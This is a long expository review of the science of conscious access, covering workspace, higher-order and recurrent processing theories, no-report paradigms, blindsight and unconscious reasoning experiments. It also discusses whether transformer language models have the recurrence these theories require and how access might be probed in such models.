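Visual signals first travel forward from the primary visual cortex to areas that extract more complex features. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that this feedback makes the difference between unconscious processing and experience. The feedback builds up first within the visual areas and may then spread to the parietal and frontal areas involved in report. According to the theory, the person has an experience once the local feedback is established, even if it never spreads further.

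Dehaene and colleagues accept this sequence in their 2006 paper, but disagree with Lamme about what to call its middle stage. They call it preconscious, while he regards it as already phenomenally conscious. Much of the argument concerns an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling, who briefly showed people an array of letters. They said they had seen the whole array, but they could report only one row or column, which the experimenter indicated after the letters had gone. Lamme and Block take this to suggest that people experience all the letters before attention selects a few.

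Dehaene and colleagues reply that people overestimate how much they see. In change blindness experiments, people who say they see a whole scene fail to notice when an important part of it changes. They may believe they see everything because they can look at any part and get information about it. This explains why people's claims about the array of letters aren't decisive, but it doesn't show that they lacked the experience. In 2006, Dehaene and colleagues thought that scientists could not yet settle whether people have experiences they can't report. Either way, the letters are briefly accessible, and only the ones that attention selects are accessed.

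If Lamme is right, feedback in the sensory areas determines whether information that guides behaviour without report is conscious. Failures of report and of global access would then not mark the boundary of experience. Lau and Rosenthal group Lamme's theory with other "first-order" theories, which hold that consciousness depends on sensory activity alone. Most of these theories attribute unconscious perception either to weak signals or to a different pathway through the brain. D.B.'s case is a problem for the weak-signal explanation, because he detected the striped patch better in his blind field than in his sighted one. The pathway explanation remains possible, since damage to his visual cortex may have left other routes intact.

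### Does a transformer have the recurrence these theories require?

A transformer passes each token's vector through its layers once, and later layers don't feed back into earlier ones. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a key difference from the brain, where loops within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, keep information in the workspace. A transformer is also inactive when it isn't processing input, whereas a resting brain has patterns of spontaneous activity that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt. The lack of feedback is an even more serious objection under recurrent processing theory, which holds that feedback makes processing conscious.

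One reply is that the layers can take the place of steps in time. A simple recurrent network applies the same function f to its state h at every step:

h(t + 1) = f(h(t)).

Running this network for 40 steps gives the same result as a stack of 40 layers that each compute f. The layers of most transformers compute different functions, but they can still work through a problem in stages, as when a model does mental arithmetic. A feedforward system can therefore do some of the same computation as a recurrent one, but it can't run for more steps than it has layers. Its later layers also don't change the activity of earlier ones, whereas feedback in the brain changes the activity of the areas that sent the signal.

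The other reply is that the model reads its own output, so its current state can influence its future states for as long as it keeps writing. This is a real loop, but in the standard design it carries little information. When a layer uses attention to read from earlier positions, it gets only what the layers below it computed there. The results of the last layers can therefore reach the first layers at the next position only through the choice of token, which carries far less information than feedback between brain areas can.

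How well these replies work depends on the theory. Workspace theory requires a system to select, hold and broadcast information, and several layers together with the generated text might do this without loops like the brain's. Dehaene and Naccache think that the layers and the text may narrow the gap between transformers and the brain, but don't claim that they close it. Higher-order theories don't obviously require loops either, since a later layer could represent the state of an earlier one. Recurrent processing theory is harder to satisfy. If Lamme's claim is about physical feedback between sensory areas, a stack of layers lacks the required feedback, however closely it imitates the computation. Access is easier to settle, because researchers can test whether a model uses information for report, reasoning and control without first deciding whether it is recurrent.

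### The theories and the three profiles

The theories differ most over information that a system can use in multistep reasoning but can't report. On Rosenthal's theory, this is to be expected of unconscious thinking, provided nothing else is blocking the report. On workspace theory, it is an anomaly, because a broadcast should reach both reasoning and speech. A workspace theorist would have to conclude either that the connection to speech had failed or that the reasoning was a fixed routine that didn't need the workspace. The second explanation is less plausible the more varied the reasoning is.

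| Profile | Global workspace theory | Higher-order theories | Recurrent processing theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable only locally | Marks the boundary: the information affects one process but has not entered the workspace | Irrelevant by itself: what matters is whether the system represents itself as being in the state | Irrelevant: sensory feedback could make the information conscious even if only one process uses it |
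| Usable in multistep reasoning yet unreportable | Anomalous: varied reasoning suggests broadcast with a failed link to report, while one fixed chain does not suggest broadcast | Marks the boundary, unless something else blocks the report | Irrelevant: experience requires neither reasoning nor report |
| Reportable only under probing | Preconscious if the probe brings the information into general use; still outside the workspace if it produces only a guess | Unconscious before the probe; conscious afterwards only if the system comes to represent its own state | Irrelevant: the information could be conscious before the probe, as Lamme holds for the letters in Sperling's array |

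## Can access be measured without asking for a report?

Much of the brain evidence for these theories depends on report. In a typical experiment, researchers show someone the same faint stimulus many times, sort the trials by whether she said she saw it, and compare her brain activity in the two sets. The stimulus is identical throughout, so it can't explain any difference. But reporting a stimulus takes mental work, and some of the difference may come from that work.

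Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, point out that a person who sees a square has to keep it in working memory, use it to decide on an answer, and respond, while a person who misses it decides and responds with no square to remember. Asking for a button press on every trial therefore equates the movements but not the thinking that leads up to them. Pitts and his co-authors compare the researcher to someone who wants to know when the light inside a refrigerator is on. The light is on every time he opens the door to check, but this doesn't tell him whether it was on while the door was shut.

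In a study of experience, this remembering and deciding is a possible confound. A study of access has a narrower problem, because access is availability for such uses. The brain activity it measures may come from answering one particular question rather than from making the information available for many purposes.

In no-report paradigms, experimenters infer what a subject perceives from a measure other than report. Some replace the report with a bodily signal, while others make the stimulus irrelevant to the task and ask about it later.

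### Eye movements during binocular rivalry

When a person's two eyes receive different images, she usually sees one image for a few seconds and then the other, although the images stay the same. This alternation is called binocular rivalry. If the images move in opposite directions, her eye movements indicate which one she sees. Her eyes follow the motion she perceives and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus.

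Frässle and colleagues used this reflex in a brain-imaging study in 2014. According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, they first showed that it matched what people said they saw. They then compared an active condition, in which people reported what they saw, with a passive one, in which they only watched and the researchers inferred each switch from their eyes. They compared both conditions with a replay, in which the image on the screen actually changed, to isolate activity specific to rivalry. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes a near-total reduction in rivalry-related frontal activity during passive viewing. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this activity reflected reporting or introspection and did not drive the switches.

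This is limited evidence about access because people also become aware of a new image during the replay. The comparison therefore removes any frontal activity that rivalry and replay have in common, including activity that makes an image available for general use. The remaining activity relates to how perception switches while the screen stays the same, and how people respond to the switch.

### The P3b

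The P3b is a wave of positive voltage that electrodes pick up over the top and back of the head, starting about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. It is large when people report seeing something and small or absent when they don't, so workspace theorists proposed it as a signature of conscious access.

Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, tested this with 32 people. They showed a grid of short lines, which sometimes formed a square, surrounded by a ring of disks. In the first phase, people watched the ring for a dim disk, and half of them never noticed the squares. The researchers then asked everyone about the squares, which drew attention to them. In the second phase, people did the same task and everyone noticed the squares, though the squares were irrelevant to the task. In the third phase, people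 looked for diamonds in the grid, so they had to tell them apart from the squares, but they still didn't respond to the squares.

In the first phase, the people who missed the squares had an average voltage of 0.94 microvolts after a square and 0.90 after a random pattern. Once they had noticed the squares, the averages were 0.69 and 0.46, which is not a significant difference. A clear P3b appeared only in the third phase, when the averages were 4.29 microvolts after a square and 1.23 after a random pattern. So the P3b appeared when the squares mattered to the task, and awareness of them was not enough to produce it.

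One weakness is that people answered the questions about awareness after a block of 600 trials. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* objects that they were probably generalising from memories of something irrelevant that happened, on average, more than five minutes earlier. They might have seen the squares on only some of the trials.

The masking experiment in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard showed 18 people squares and red lines for either 16 milliseconds, which was too short for them to detect the stimuli, or 300 milliseconds, at which they detected about 98% of the stimuli in a separate test. People had to look for a particular shape in some blocks and a particular number of red lines in others, so each kind of stimulus was relevant to the task in half of the blocks.

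| Condition | P3b for squares (microvolts) | P3b for red lines (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and relevant | 7.72 | 8.28 |
| Visible and irrelevant | No significant effect | 1.73 |
| Too brief to see, but relevant | No significant effect | 1.31 |
| Too brief to see and irrelevant | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The red lines produced a small P3b when people couldn't see them but were looking for red lines. An earlier negative wave, between 200 and 240 milliseconds, followed visibility more closely. It appeared for both kinds of stimulus when they were visible and for neither when they were invisible. But for squares it was twice as large when they were relevant, and the researchers leave open whether it reflects awareness or attention to an object.

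Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*, had people report what they saw on half of the trials and just look on the other half. They found a robust P3b with report and none without it. This could be because people pay less attention, and so see less clearly, when they don't have to report. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, found that people did see less clearly without report, but that degrading what people saw in this way did not change the size of the P3b. Since several designs agree, the P3b is a poor marker of the access boundary. People can see a stimulus well enough to describe it later without producing the wave.

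### A late response without a task

Losing the P3b would be a more serious problem for workspace theory if all late activity disappeared with it. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) played vowels in continuous noise to 20 people at five levels of loudness around the threshold of hearing. In an active session, people identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic.

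Sergent and her colleagues measured how much the brain's response varied between trials with the same sound. If the response grows with loudness, responses at any one level should cluster around a single value. If the brain instead enters one of two states, sounds near the threshold should produce a mixture of strong and weak responses, and so more variation than very faint or very clear sounds. This extra variation appeared between about 250 and 700 milliseconds after the vowel. The researchers could also use the state of a listener's brain to predict fairly well whether she would say she had heard a vowel, though they had fitted the model without using anyone's answers.

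In the passive session, the P300, the wider wave to which the P3b belongs, disappeared. Other late activity still fell into two states, although the strong state required a louder sound, as one would expect if people weren't listening for it. At random moments the researchers asked people what was on their minds, and 19% of the answers were "the sound". Activity after the preceding vowel predicted when people would give this answer. Seven more people who did only the passive session showed the same pattern, so the pattern wasn't a habit left over from the active session.

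Sergent and colleagues propose that without a task, the brain shares information across a "global playground", a broad network that keeps the information available without putting it to any particular use. A task adds decision-making and turns the playground into a workspace. On this view, information becomes accessible to many processes before the person decides what to do with it.

The evidence is weakest for calling the activity "global". Electrodes on the scalp locate activity poorly, and the researchers acknowledge that the apparent frontal activity in the passive session might have come from the temporal lobes, which process sound. In that case, the response in that session would be sustained activity within sensory areas, which fits recurrent processing theory at least as well. The experiment also didn't test whether people could reason from the vowels in the passive session. It does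 show that a two-state response doesn't depend on a request for report, and that this response predicts what people will say is on their minds.

### What does the prefrontal cortex represent when nobody asks?

A much larger experiment looked for the content of perception in the prefrontal cortex. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the work of the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of the two rival theories and neutral researchers agreed on predictions in advance. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly towards the back of the cortex.

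The 256 participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. In some blocks they looked for a particular face and a particular object. In others they looked for a letter and a letter-like shape, which made faces and objects irrelevant. The researchers trained classifiers to tell faces from objects using brain activity from those blocks, then tested them on the blocks where faces and objects were relevant. With electrodes inside the skull, accuracy was about 70% in prefrontal areas and over 95% in posterior areas, compared with 50% for guessing. So the prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw even when their task didn't concern it.

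Prefrontal areas seemed to carry much less of the detail. The direction a face was turned never mattered to the task, and the researchers could not decode it from these areas with either intracranial electrodes or functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. Magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, gave 35% accuracy against a chance level of 33%, and this small effect may have come from signals leaking from areas further back. The researchers found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object people were seeing.

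A workspace theorist could reply that the orientation of the face was accessible, since anyone could have reported it if asked, but that nobody was accessing it. Workspace theory would then imply that orientation is unconscious until someone needs it, whereas Ferrante and colleagues regard it as clearly part of what people experienced. The positive result is also open to question, because someone looking for a certain letter may classify a face as "not a letter" before ignoring it. The researchers couldn't rule out that people were still engaging with the categories of irrelevant stimuli.

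### Block's objection

In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), Block argues that this difficulty affects the whole approach. Telling people they needn't report a stimulus doesn't stop them from thinking about it. Someone who passively watches two images alternate may notice each change, or wonder which image will appear next. Brain activity that remains when no report is required could therefore come from these thoughts.

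Block's solution is a "no-cognition" paradigm, in which perception changes but gives people nothing to think about. He builds on a form of binocular rivalry that Brascamp and colleagues developed, in which the two eyes' images are so alike that people can't tell when one replaces the other. These switches produced much less frontal activity than easily noticeable ones. If perception does switch, Block can argue that the usual frontal activity comes from noticing the change, and that experience can change without it.

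This may be a good way to study experience, but it can't show where access begins and ends. If people can't notice a switch, the difference between the two images isn't available to them for reasoning or report, so the method removes what a study of access needs to measure. The unprompted thoughts that trouble Block are evidence of access by his own definition, because a person who wonders about an image is using it in thought.

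### The case for report and the prefrontal cortex

The philosophers Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales defend prefrontal theories in *Minority Reports* (2020). They argue that the need to report is a poor explanation of the difference between conscious and unconscious trials, since people have to report on both. Pitts and his co-authors reply that only someone who saw the stimulus has anything to keep in memory for the report.

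Whether this reply succeeds depends on why the brain stores the square in memory. If it does so only to choose a button, the activity belongs to the report. If it stores the square in a form the person could also use to plan, compare or draw conclusions, the activity is part of access itself. Studies in which participants answer the same question on every trial can't distinguish these possibilities, but they leave Michel and Morales with a stronger case about access than about experience.

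Recordings from monkeys also suggest that brain scans of passive viewers miss some prefrontal activity. Researchers recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of macaques during binocular rivalry, without training them to report, and inferred what they saw from the same eye reflex. Bursts of low-frequency activity came before spontaneous switches in perception, and groups of neurons there signalled which direction of motion the animals perceived. A scan that averages over many neurons could easily miss this direction signal, because two groups that signal different images may produce the same total activity. The monkeys may have been thinking about what they saw, so these results don't answer Block's objection.

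### Validating a substitute

Researchers trust the eye reflex because it matches what people say. They therefore need reports to validate a substitute for report, and the substitute may repeat any errors in those reports. If people regularly fail to report some of what they perceive, a signal chosen for its agreement with reports is likely to miss it too. If the signal does detect it, researchers may dismiss the disagreement as noise.

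Researchers also have to assume that a signal they validated against reports means the same thing when no one is reporting. In *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability*, the number of switches inferred from people's eyes correlated strongly across people with the number they reported by hand. But the eye-movement reflex, optokinetic nystagmus, doesn't always work as a measure. In *Neither the number of feature dimensions nor their task relevance*, researchers expected their moving stimuli to produce it but found no clear sign of it. In *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry*, Fujiwara, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested it separately in people with Parkinson's disease, because its success in healthy people didn't guarantee that it would work for them.

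A validated substitute can still show things that reports can't. It lets researchers track what someone perceives without asking for a report, and see which brain activity disappears when the reporting stops. In the pupil study, this helped separate a constriction that accompanied the change in perception from a dilation that accompanied the task. Reflexes can also record perception in finer detail than button presses. *Perceptual Rivalry* used reflexes to show that one image often gives way to the other gradually, whereas a choice between two buttons would suggest a sudden change.

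A person's eye movements may indicate a brief switch between images that she doesn't report. She may have perceived the other image too briefly to report it, or her eyes may have followed motion she never perceived, as can happen in blindsight. More eye measurements won't show which happened. Testing whether she can use the direction of motion in a new task would help, because it checks the eye signal against a use of the information other than report.

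### Reported and reportable

The experiments are good evidence that people can access information without reporting it. People can notice a square on a screen and describe it several minutes later, even though nobody asked them to report it while it was there. Some of the brain activity that researchers once associated with access depends on the task, and access can occur without it.

Experiments that don't ask for a report don't show that information can be accessed without being reportable. Pitts and his co-authors count people as aware of a stimulus only if they could report it, whether or not they do. Participants in the other human studies could also speak and press buttons, and researchers asked them when they wanted to check what participants had perceived. The experiments therefore vary whether people report information while leaving them able to report it. To find out whether reportability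 is necessary for access, researchers would need a case in which someone uses information flexibly in reasoning or action but can't report it even when asked.

### A comparable procedure for a language model

To run a similar experiment on a model, researchers need an internal measure that they can calibrate on trials with a report and then apply to trials without one. They might give the model stories that imply rain without mentioning it, ask about the weather, and look for a pattern in the residual stream that predicts its answers. Some of the stories should mislead the model into answering wrongly. Otherwise the measure might track what a story implies even when the model's answers don't reflect it. Rivalry serves the same purpose in human experiments, because what people see changes while the images stay the same.

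The researchers would then look for the pattern while the model does something else with the stories, such as continuing them or counting the characters. The Jacobian lens is a report-based measure that researchers can already use in this way. It finds directions that, on average, dispose a model to say a given word.

Because attention brings in nothing from later positions, a question at the end of a story can't change what the model computes while reading it. Researchers can therefore avoid activity that comes from preparing the answer by measuring activity during the story. They can then put the question before the story to see what changes when the weather is relevant from the start, much as Pitts and his co-authors did by making the squares relevant.

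Dehaene and Naccache suggest adding a test for all-or-none responses. Researchers would show a model images at different levels of contrast and check whether the representations that the lens finds switch on suddenly at some threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At that threshold, strong and weak responses should form two groups, as they did for the vowels. A model normally computes the same activations each time it is shown the same image, so the researchers would have to vary the input slightly to see two groups. Dehaene and Naccache add that, in a later analysis of ambiguous evidence, early layers represented the ambiguity, while the representations found by the lens quickly settled on one interpretation.

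Researchers can also check a model's unreported trials in a way that is impossible with people. They can run the same story twice, followed once by a question about the weather and once by a different task, and the model's state at the end of the story will be the same both times. Because each unreported trial has a matching reported one, they don't have to assume that the measure still works when nobody asks. But if the measure indicates rain and the model reports dry weather when asked, the result is ambiguous in the same way as the unreported eye movement. The model may hold information about the rain that it can't report, or the measure may be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the rain affects the model's reasoning.

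## Can people reason with information they cannot report?

Someone may be unable to report information she is reasoning with because, for example, a stroke has damaged her speech, even though she is well aware of the information. Or she may speak normally but draw a conclusion from something she doesn't know she has seen. Only in the second case could the information itself be available for reasoning but not for report.

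### Thinking after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, and it can leave much of a person's reasoning intact. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with Broca's aphasia, a form that mainly affects speaking, who was very poor at recalling arithmetical facts but excellent at working them out from other facts. Someone who can't recall 7 × 8 might start from 7 × 7 = 49 and add 7. The patient had poor verbal working memory, so silent speech probably doesn't explain this skill. Another patient had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually erodes knowledge of what words and things mean. This patient had lost most arithmetical facts but was outstanding at Sudoku, where each number restricts what can go elsewhere in the grid.

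Brain scans are consistent with these cases. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* cites studies in which the regions that respond to words and sentences did not respond to mental arithmetic or computer programming. In its own experiment, the language regions were active while people combined concepts without words, but people did not need those regions to do the task.

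Exact arithmetic may depend on language more than the individual patients suggest. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, stroke patients with more severe aphasia also had more trouble with precise numbers, which was associated mainly with damage to language areas. Their skill with approximate numbers was independent of their language problems. But one stroke can damage neighbouring areas with different functions, so a correlation across many patients doesn't refute the cases in which reasoning survived.

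Aphasia makes it harder for people to report anything, including what they are plainly thinking about, so none of this is evidence of an access boundary. The fault is in an output channel, as it is for the paralysed chess player. A patient who writes a 7 in an empty Sudoku square has reported a conclusion, if an agreed signal counts as a report. These patients therefore don't show that anyone can reason from information they have no means of indicating.

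### Chaining two operations on an unseen digit

To test this, researchers need people who can report normally and a stimulus they can't see. A common method is masking, in which a digit appears very briefly, and a pattern shown just before or after it keeps people from noticing it.

An unseen number can affect a simple judgement. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes a task in which people decide whether a visible number is larger or smaller than 5. They answer faster and more accurately if a masked number shown just before it was on the same side of 5. Many laboratories have found this effect. As with the prepared button presses, Dehaene thinks the masked number only triggers a process people have set up consciously.

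In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene asked whether people could use the result of one operation on an unseen digit as the input to another. Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill give an example of such a task in *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, where a person adds 2 to a digit and then compares the result with 5. If the digit is 4, someone who chains the operations gets 6 and answers "larger", while someone who skips the addition compares 4 with 5 and answers "smaller". The answer can therefore show whether the person did both operations or only the comparison.

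Sackur and Dehaene found that people could perform either an addition or a comparison on a digit they had not consciously seen, but could not chain the two by comparing the result of the addition. Chaining was slow and effortful even when people saw the digit. The comparison started on the original digit before the result of the addition was ready, so the two operations partly overlapped when they should have run one after the other.

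This is the most direct human evidence on multistep reasoning without report, and it is negative. However, a masked digit produces a weak signal, and each operation may weaken it further, so two operations might leave an effect too small to measure even if awareness made no difference. Chaining is also imperfect even under good conditions, so it would be among the first abilities to fail when the signal is poor.

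### Claims of unconscious arithmetic

In 2012 Sklar and colleagues reported that people could read and do arithmetic unconsciously. Their senior author, Ran Hassin, holds that unconscious processes can perform the same functions as conscious ones. *Definitely maybe* explains why the group chose continuous flash suppression, in which patterns flashed to one eye stop a person from seeing what is shown to the other. Masking can hide a stimulus only if it is very brief, but suppression can hide an expression for much longer, which may leave time for a calculation.

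The researchers showed phrases or single-digit equations to the suppressed eye and measured how long these took to become visible, or whether they influenced a related decision. If an unseen equation helps someone respond to its answer, some process in her has presumably calculated that answer. If the equation has more than one operation, such a calculation would contradict the result from masked digits.

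Showing that people had not seen the equations is difficult. David Shanks reports in *Regressive research* that only three of the nine experiments included an objective test of awareness. He also argues against using such a test to pick out unaware participants afterwards, because the test is noisy. Suppose a participant sees the stimuli just well enough to get 60% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. On a test of 20 trials, she has about a one in four chance of scoring 50% or less. Researchers who keep everyone with such a score will keep some people who saw the stimuli but scored low by chance, and any effect in the selected group could come from them. Shanks applies this argument to one of the arithmetic experiments.

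There is also evidence against the claim about reading. Heyman and Moors (2014), in *Frequent Words Do Not Break Continuous Flash Suppression Differently*, found that real words did not emerge from suppression faster than invented ones, and that common words had no advantage over rare ones. A second experiment gave the same result. The researchers did find the well-known difference between upright and inverted faces with the same equipment, so their method could detect some effects of content. The study did not repeat the arithmetic experiments, but it casts doubt on whether people process the meaning of suppressed symbols at all.

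Some researchers suggested that people process the meaning of a suppressed stimulus when they direct their attention away from it. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, tested this with numbers and found no such effect. They describe the findings on suppression as strikingly heterogeneous. The claim that people can do arithmetic unconsciously therefore relies on a disputed analysis and has too little independent support to base a theory on.

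### Remembering something unseen

To reason in several steps, a person must hold intermediate results. Most theories of working memory, the store in which people keep information for current use, assume that people are conscious of what they hold there. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* notes that the influence of an unseen stimulus usually lasts only a few hundred milliseconds.

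In 2011, Soto and colleagues found a much longer-lasting influence in four experiments, described in *Working Memory and Consciousness*. People tried to remember the orientation of a masked striped patch, then compared it after a delay with the orientation of a second, visible patch. They also rated the visibility of the first patch from 1 (not visible at all) to 4. In all four experiments, people did better than the 50% expected from guessing even when they gave a rating of 1. Some experiments used a five-second delay, and some showed a distracting stimulus between the two patches.

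One critic replied that performance did not decline over the delay, even though items in visual working memory seem to decay after about four seconds. The critic argued that the orientation was instead held in a more fragile short-term store. Being able to recover an orientation from a store does not show that a person can manipulate it.

Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019), in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, extended the finding to sequences. They flashed two masked positions one after the other and asked 38 people to recall both positions and their order 2.5 seconds later. They conclude that people can retain the order without being conscious of the stimuli. So memory for unseen stimuli has been found by more than one laboratory and with more than one kind of stimulus, and what people retain can have some structure. But these tasks only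 require people to compare or reproduce what they retained, not to work something out from it and then use the result.

In *How best to study the function of consciousness?*, Samaha (2015) raises a more basic doubt about whether people who give the lowest rating are completely unaware. Someone who glimpsed a faint tilt might reasonably choose "not seen" because she didn't trust the glimpse. The same doubt applies to most research on unconscious perception, including blindsight.

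### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can detect a stimulus from how willing they are to report it. It assumes that a stimulus produces an internal response that varies from trial to trial, and that noise produces some response even when no stimulus appears. The person's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average response to the stimulus and the average response to noise alone, measured in standard deviations of the response. Their criterion is the level a response must exceed before they answer "seen".

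Suppose the average response is 0 when there is only noise and 2 when there is a faint light, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The sensitivity is then 2. One observer answers "seen" whenever the response exceeds 1, which is halfway between the averages. A more cautious observer answers "seen" only when it exceeds 3.

| | Neutral observer | Cautious observer |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 1 | 3 |
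| "Seen" when the light appears | 84% | 16% |
| "Seen" when no light appears | 16% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2 | 2 |
| Correct choice between two intervals | 92% | 92% |

Researchers can recover the sensitivity from the answers alone by converting the two rates of "seen" answers into standard deviations and subtracting one from the other. The neutral observer's rates correspond to +1 and −1, and the cautious observer's to −1 and −3, so the difference is 2 for both. The cautious observer denies seeing most of the lights, but if the light appears in one of two intervals and she has to choose between them, she can pick the interval with the stronger response. Her criterion doesn't affect that choice, so she does as well as the neutral observer.

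A person's criterion for answering "yes" can depend on many things besides eyesight. Michel points out that people should answer "yes" more readily if they earn rewards for correct detections, and less readily if they have to avoid false alarms. The criterion may also depend on the other stimuli. *Who's afraid of response bias?* notes that someone who says she didn't see a stimulus may mean only that she saw it less well than the others. D.B. may have meant this in the mixed trials.

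### Is blindsight conscious vision with a cautious criterion?

If Phillips is right that blindsight patients see consciously but poorly, they are like the cautious observer, because what they see is enough for a forced choice but falls below their criterion for saying they saw something. He cites Azzopardi and Cowey's measurements of the patient G.Y. The cautious observer's criterion is 2 units above the neutral point. G.Y.'s was also about 2 when he answered yes or no, but about 0 when he chose between two intervals.

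Phillips's theory predicts that patients will report more if they become less cautious, and there is evidence that they do. When Stoerig and Barth told G.Y. to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded to the same lights across large parts of that field. In another experiment, researchers told G.Y. in advance where a black disc would flash. At two of the locations, he chose the right interval on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%. He said he was "seeing a lot".

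Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that blindsight patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. They object that merely being aware of something can't explain a correct answer about a specific feature. For example, the patient G.Y. might have learned to recognise how a stimulus affects his eye movements, and so know that something had appeared without being aware of what it was. They base their argument on faint, still or slow stimuli. In one experiment, researchers showed weaker stimuli in G.Y.'s sighted field so that he could tell them apart equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind one.

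Phillips replies to results of this kind that equal performance doesn't imply similar experience. A colour-blind driver can use a traffic light's position to tell whether it means stop, but doesn't see what other drivers see. If G.Y.'s experiences in the blind field are strange enough, he might apply a much stricter criterion before calling them seeing. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can say how the experiences differ apart from how often G.Y. reports them. They add that people with normal vision are not very good at applying different criteria in different parts of the visual field.

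The result that seemed to rule out Phillips's view came from still stimuli. In theory, sensitivity in yes-or-no tasks has a fixed relation to sensitivity in choices between intervals. This relation held for G.Y. when the stimuli moved, but when they were still he did worse at yes-or-no detection than his choices predicted. This might mean that some information influenced his choices but not his reports. Phillips prefers an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed, that G.Y.'s criterion was unstable. A shifting criterion makes yes-or-no answers look noisier but does not affect choices between intervals. If the criterion in the example above varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, researchers would estimate a yes-or-no sensitivity of 2/√2, or about 1.4, though the true value was still 2.

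Michel and Lau accept that G.Y.'s criterion may have been unstable, but they think his lack of awareness could be the cause. People with normal vision can base their answers on whether they see anything. G.Y. couldn't do this for still stimuli, so he had to keep guessing where to set his criterion. Michel and Lau distinguish a response criterion, which governs what a person says, from a perceptual criterion, which a signal must exceed before she experiences anything. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't then experience faint elephants. In mice, researchers shifted the criterion with little effect on sensitivity by directly manipulating neurons in the primary visual cortex. They did this unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too quickly for the mice to have changed their strategy.

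This makes a perceptual criterion plausible, but it doesn't show that G.Y.'s was abnormal. Phillips better explains why changing "see" to "aware" altered G.Y.'s answers so much, since new wording is more likely to change what someone says than what he perceives. But Michel and Lau better explain why G.Y. still said so little about stationary stimuli that he could tell apart well.

Neither side's account makes blindsight a case of reasoning from unreportable information. On Phillips's account, patients can report the information when asked in the right way. Michel and Lau think they cannot, but even then the information only supports a choice between options that an experimenter has supplied. Phillips insists that such a choice is voluntary, and that the information therefore gives the patient a reason for acting. But it is a reason only in a minimal sense if the patient believes he is guessing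 and draws no other conclusion from the information.

### Betting on a guess

A bet tests whether someone can use information for more than one answer. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had G.Y. decide whether a stimulus had appeared in his blind field and then bet on his decision. According to Phillips, G.Y. was right 70% of the time but bet optimally only 48% of the time. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) describes a similar result for people with normal vision, who studied strings of letters that followed complicated rules and then judged whether new strings followed them. They did better than chance but did not consistently bet high when they were right.

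When people bet on their answers, they don't have to interpret words like "aware", and money gives them a motive to use what they know. But G.Y. could bet either 1 or 2 units, and at 70% correct his average gain would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units from a low bet and 0.8 from a high one. His best strategy was to bet high every time, which requires no insight into which answers are right. Someone who doesn't do this may only be cautious. If she minds a loss two and a half times as much as she enjoys an equal gain, a low bet is worth 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05 to her and a high bet is worth −0.1, so she will prefer the low one.

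Clifford and colleagues showed that a model using the same sensory evidence for both the decision and the bet could reproduce G.Y.'s results. Persaud replies that G.Y. would still have been using the evidence well in his decisions but not in his bets, which is hard to explain if he was aware of it. However, conservative betting could explain this.

Later experiments addressed the possibility that people bet low out of caution. Dienes and Seth let people bet either on their judgement about the letters or on a random process, so nobody could avoid risk by betting low. When people chose the random process, their judgements were still better than chance. In the experiment that matched G.Y.'s performance across his blind and sighted fields, he bet high equally often in both, so he was no more averse to losses in the blind field. But Michel and Lau point out that his bets tracked his accuracy less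 well there. He seems to have known that he was generally doing well without being able to tell which answers were right.

This is good evidence of poor self-monitoring. It is less clearly evidence that G.Y. couldn't reason from what he saw, because betting well also required him to judge how reliable his answer was. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* makes a related objection in its title.

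### How much reasoning can go unreported?

People can make a single prepared judgement using information they say they haven't seen, and can probably use it to make a comparison several seconds later. There is no comparably good evidence that they can draw one conclusion from it and then use that conclusion to draw another. The best direct test found that they can't, and the main claim that they can is in doubt.

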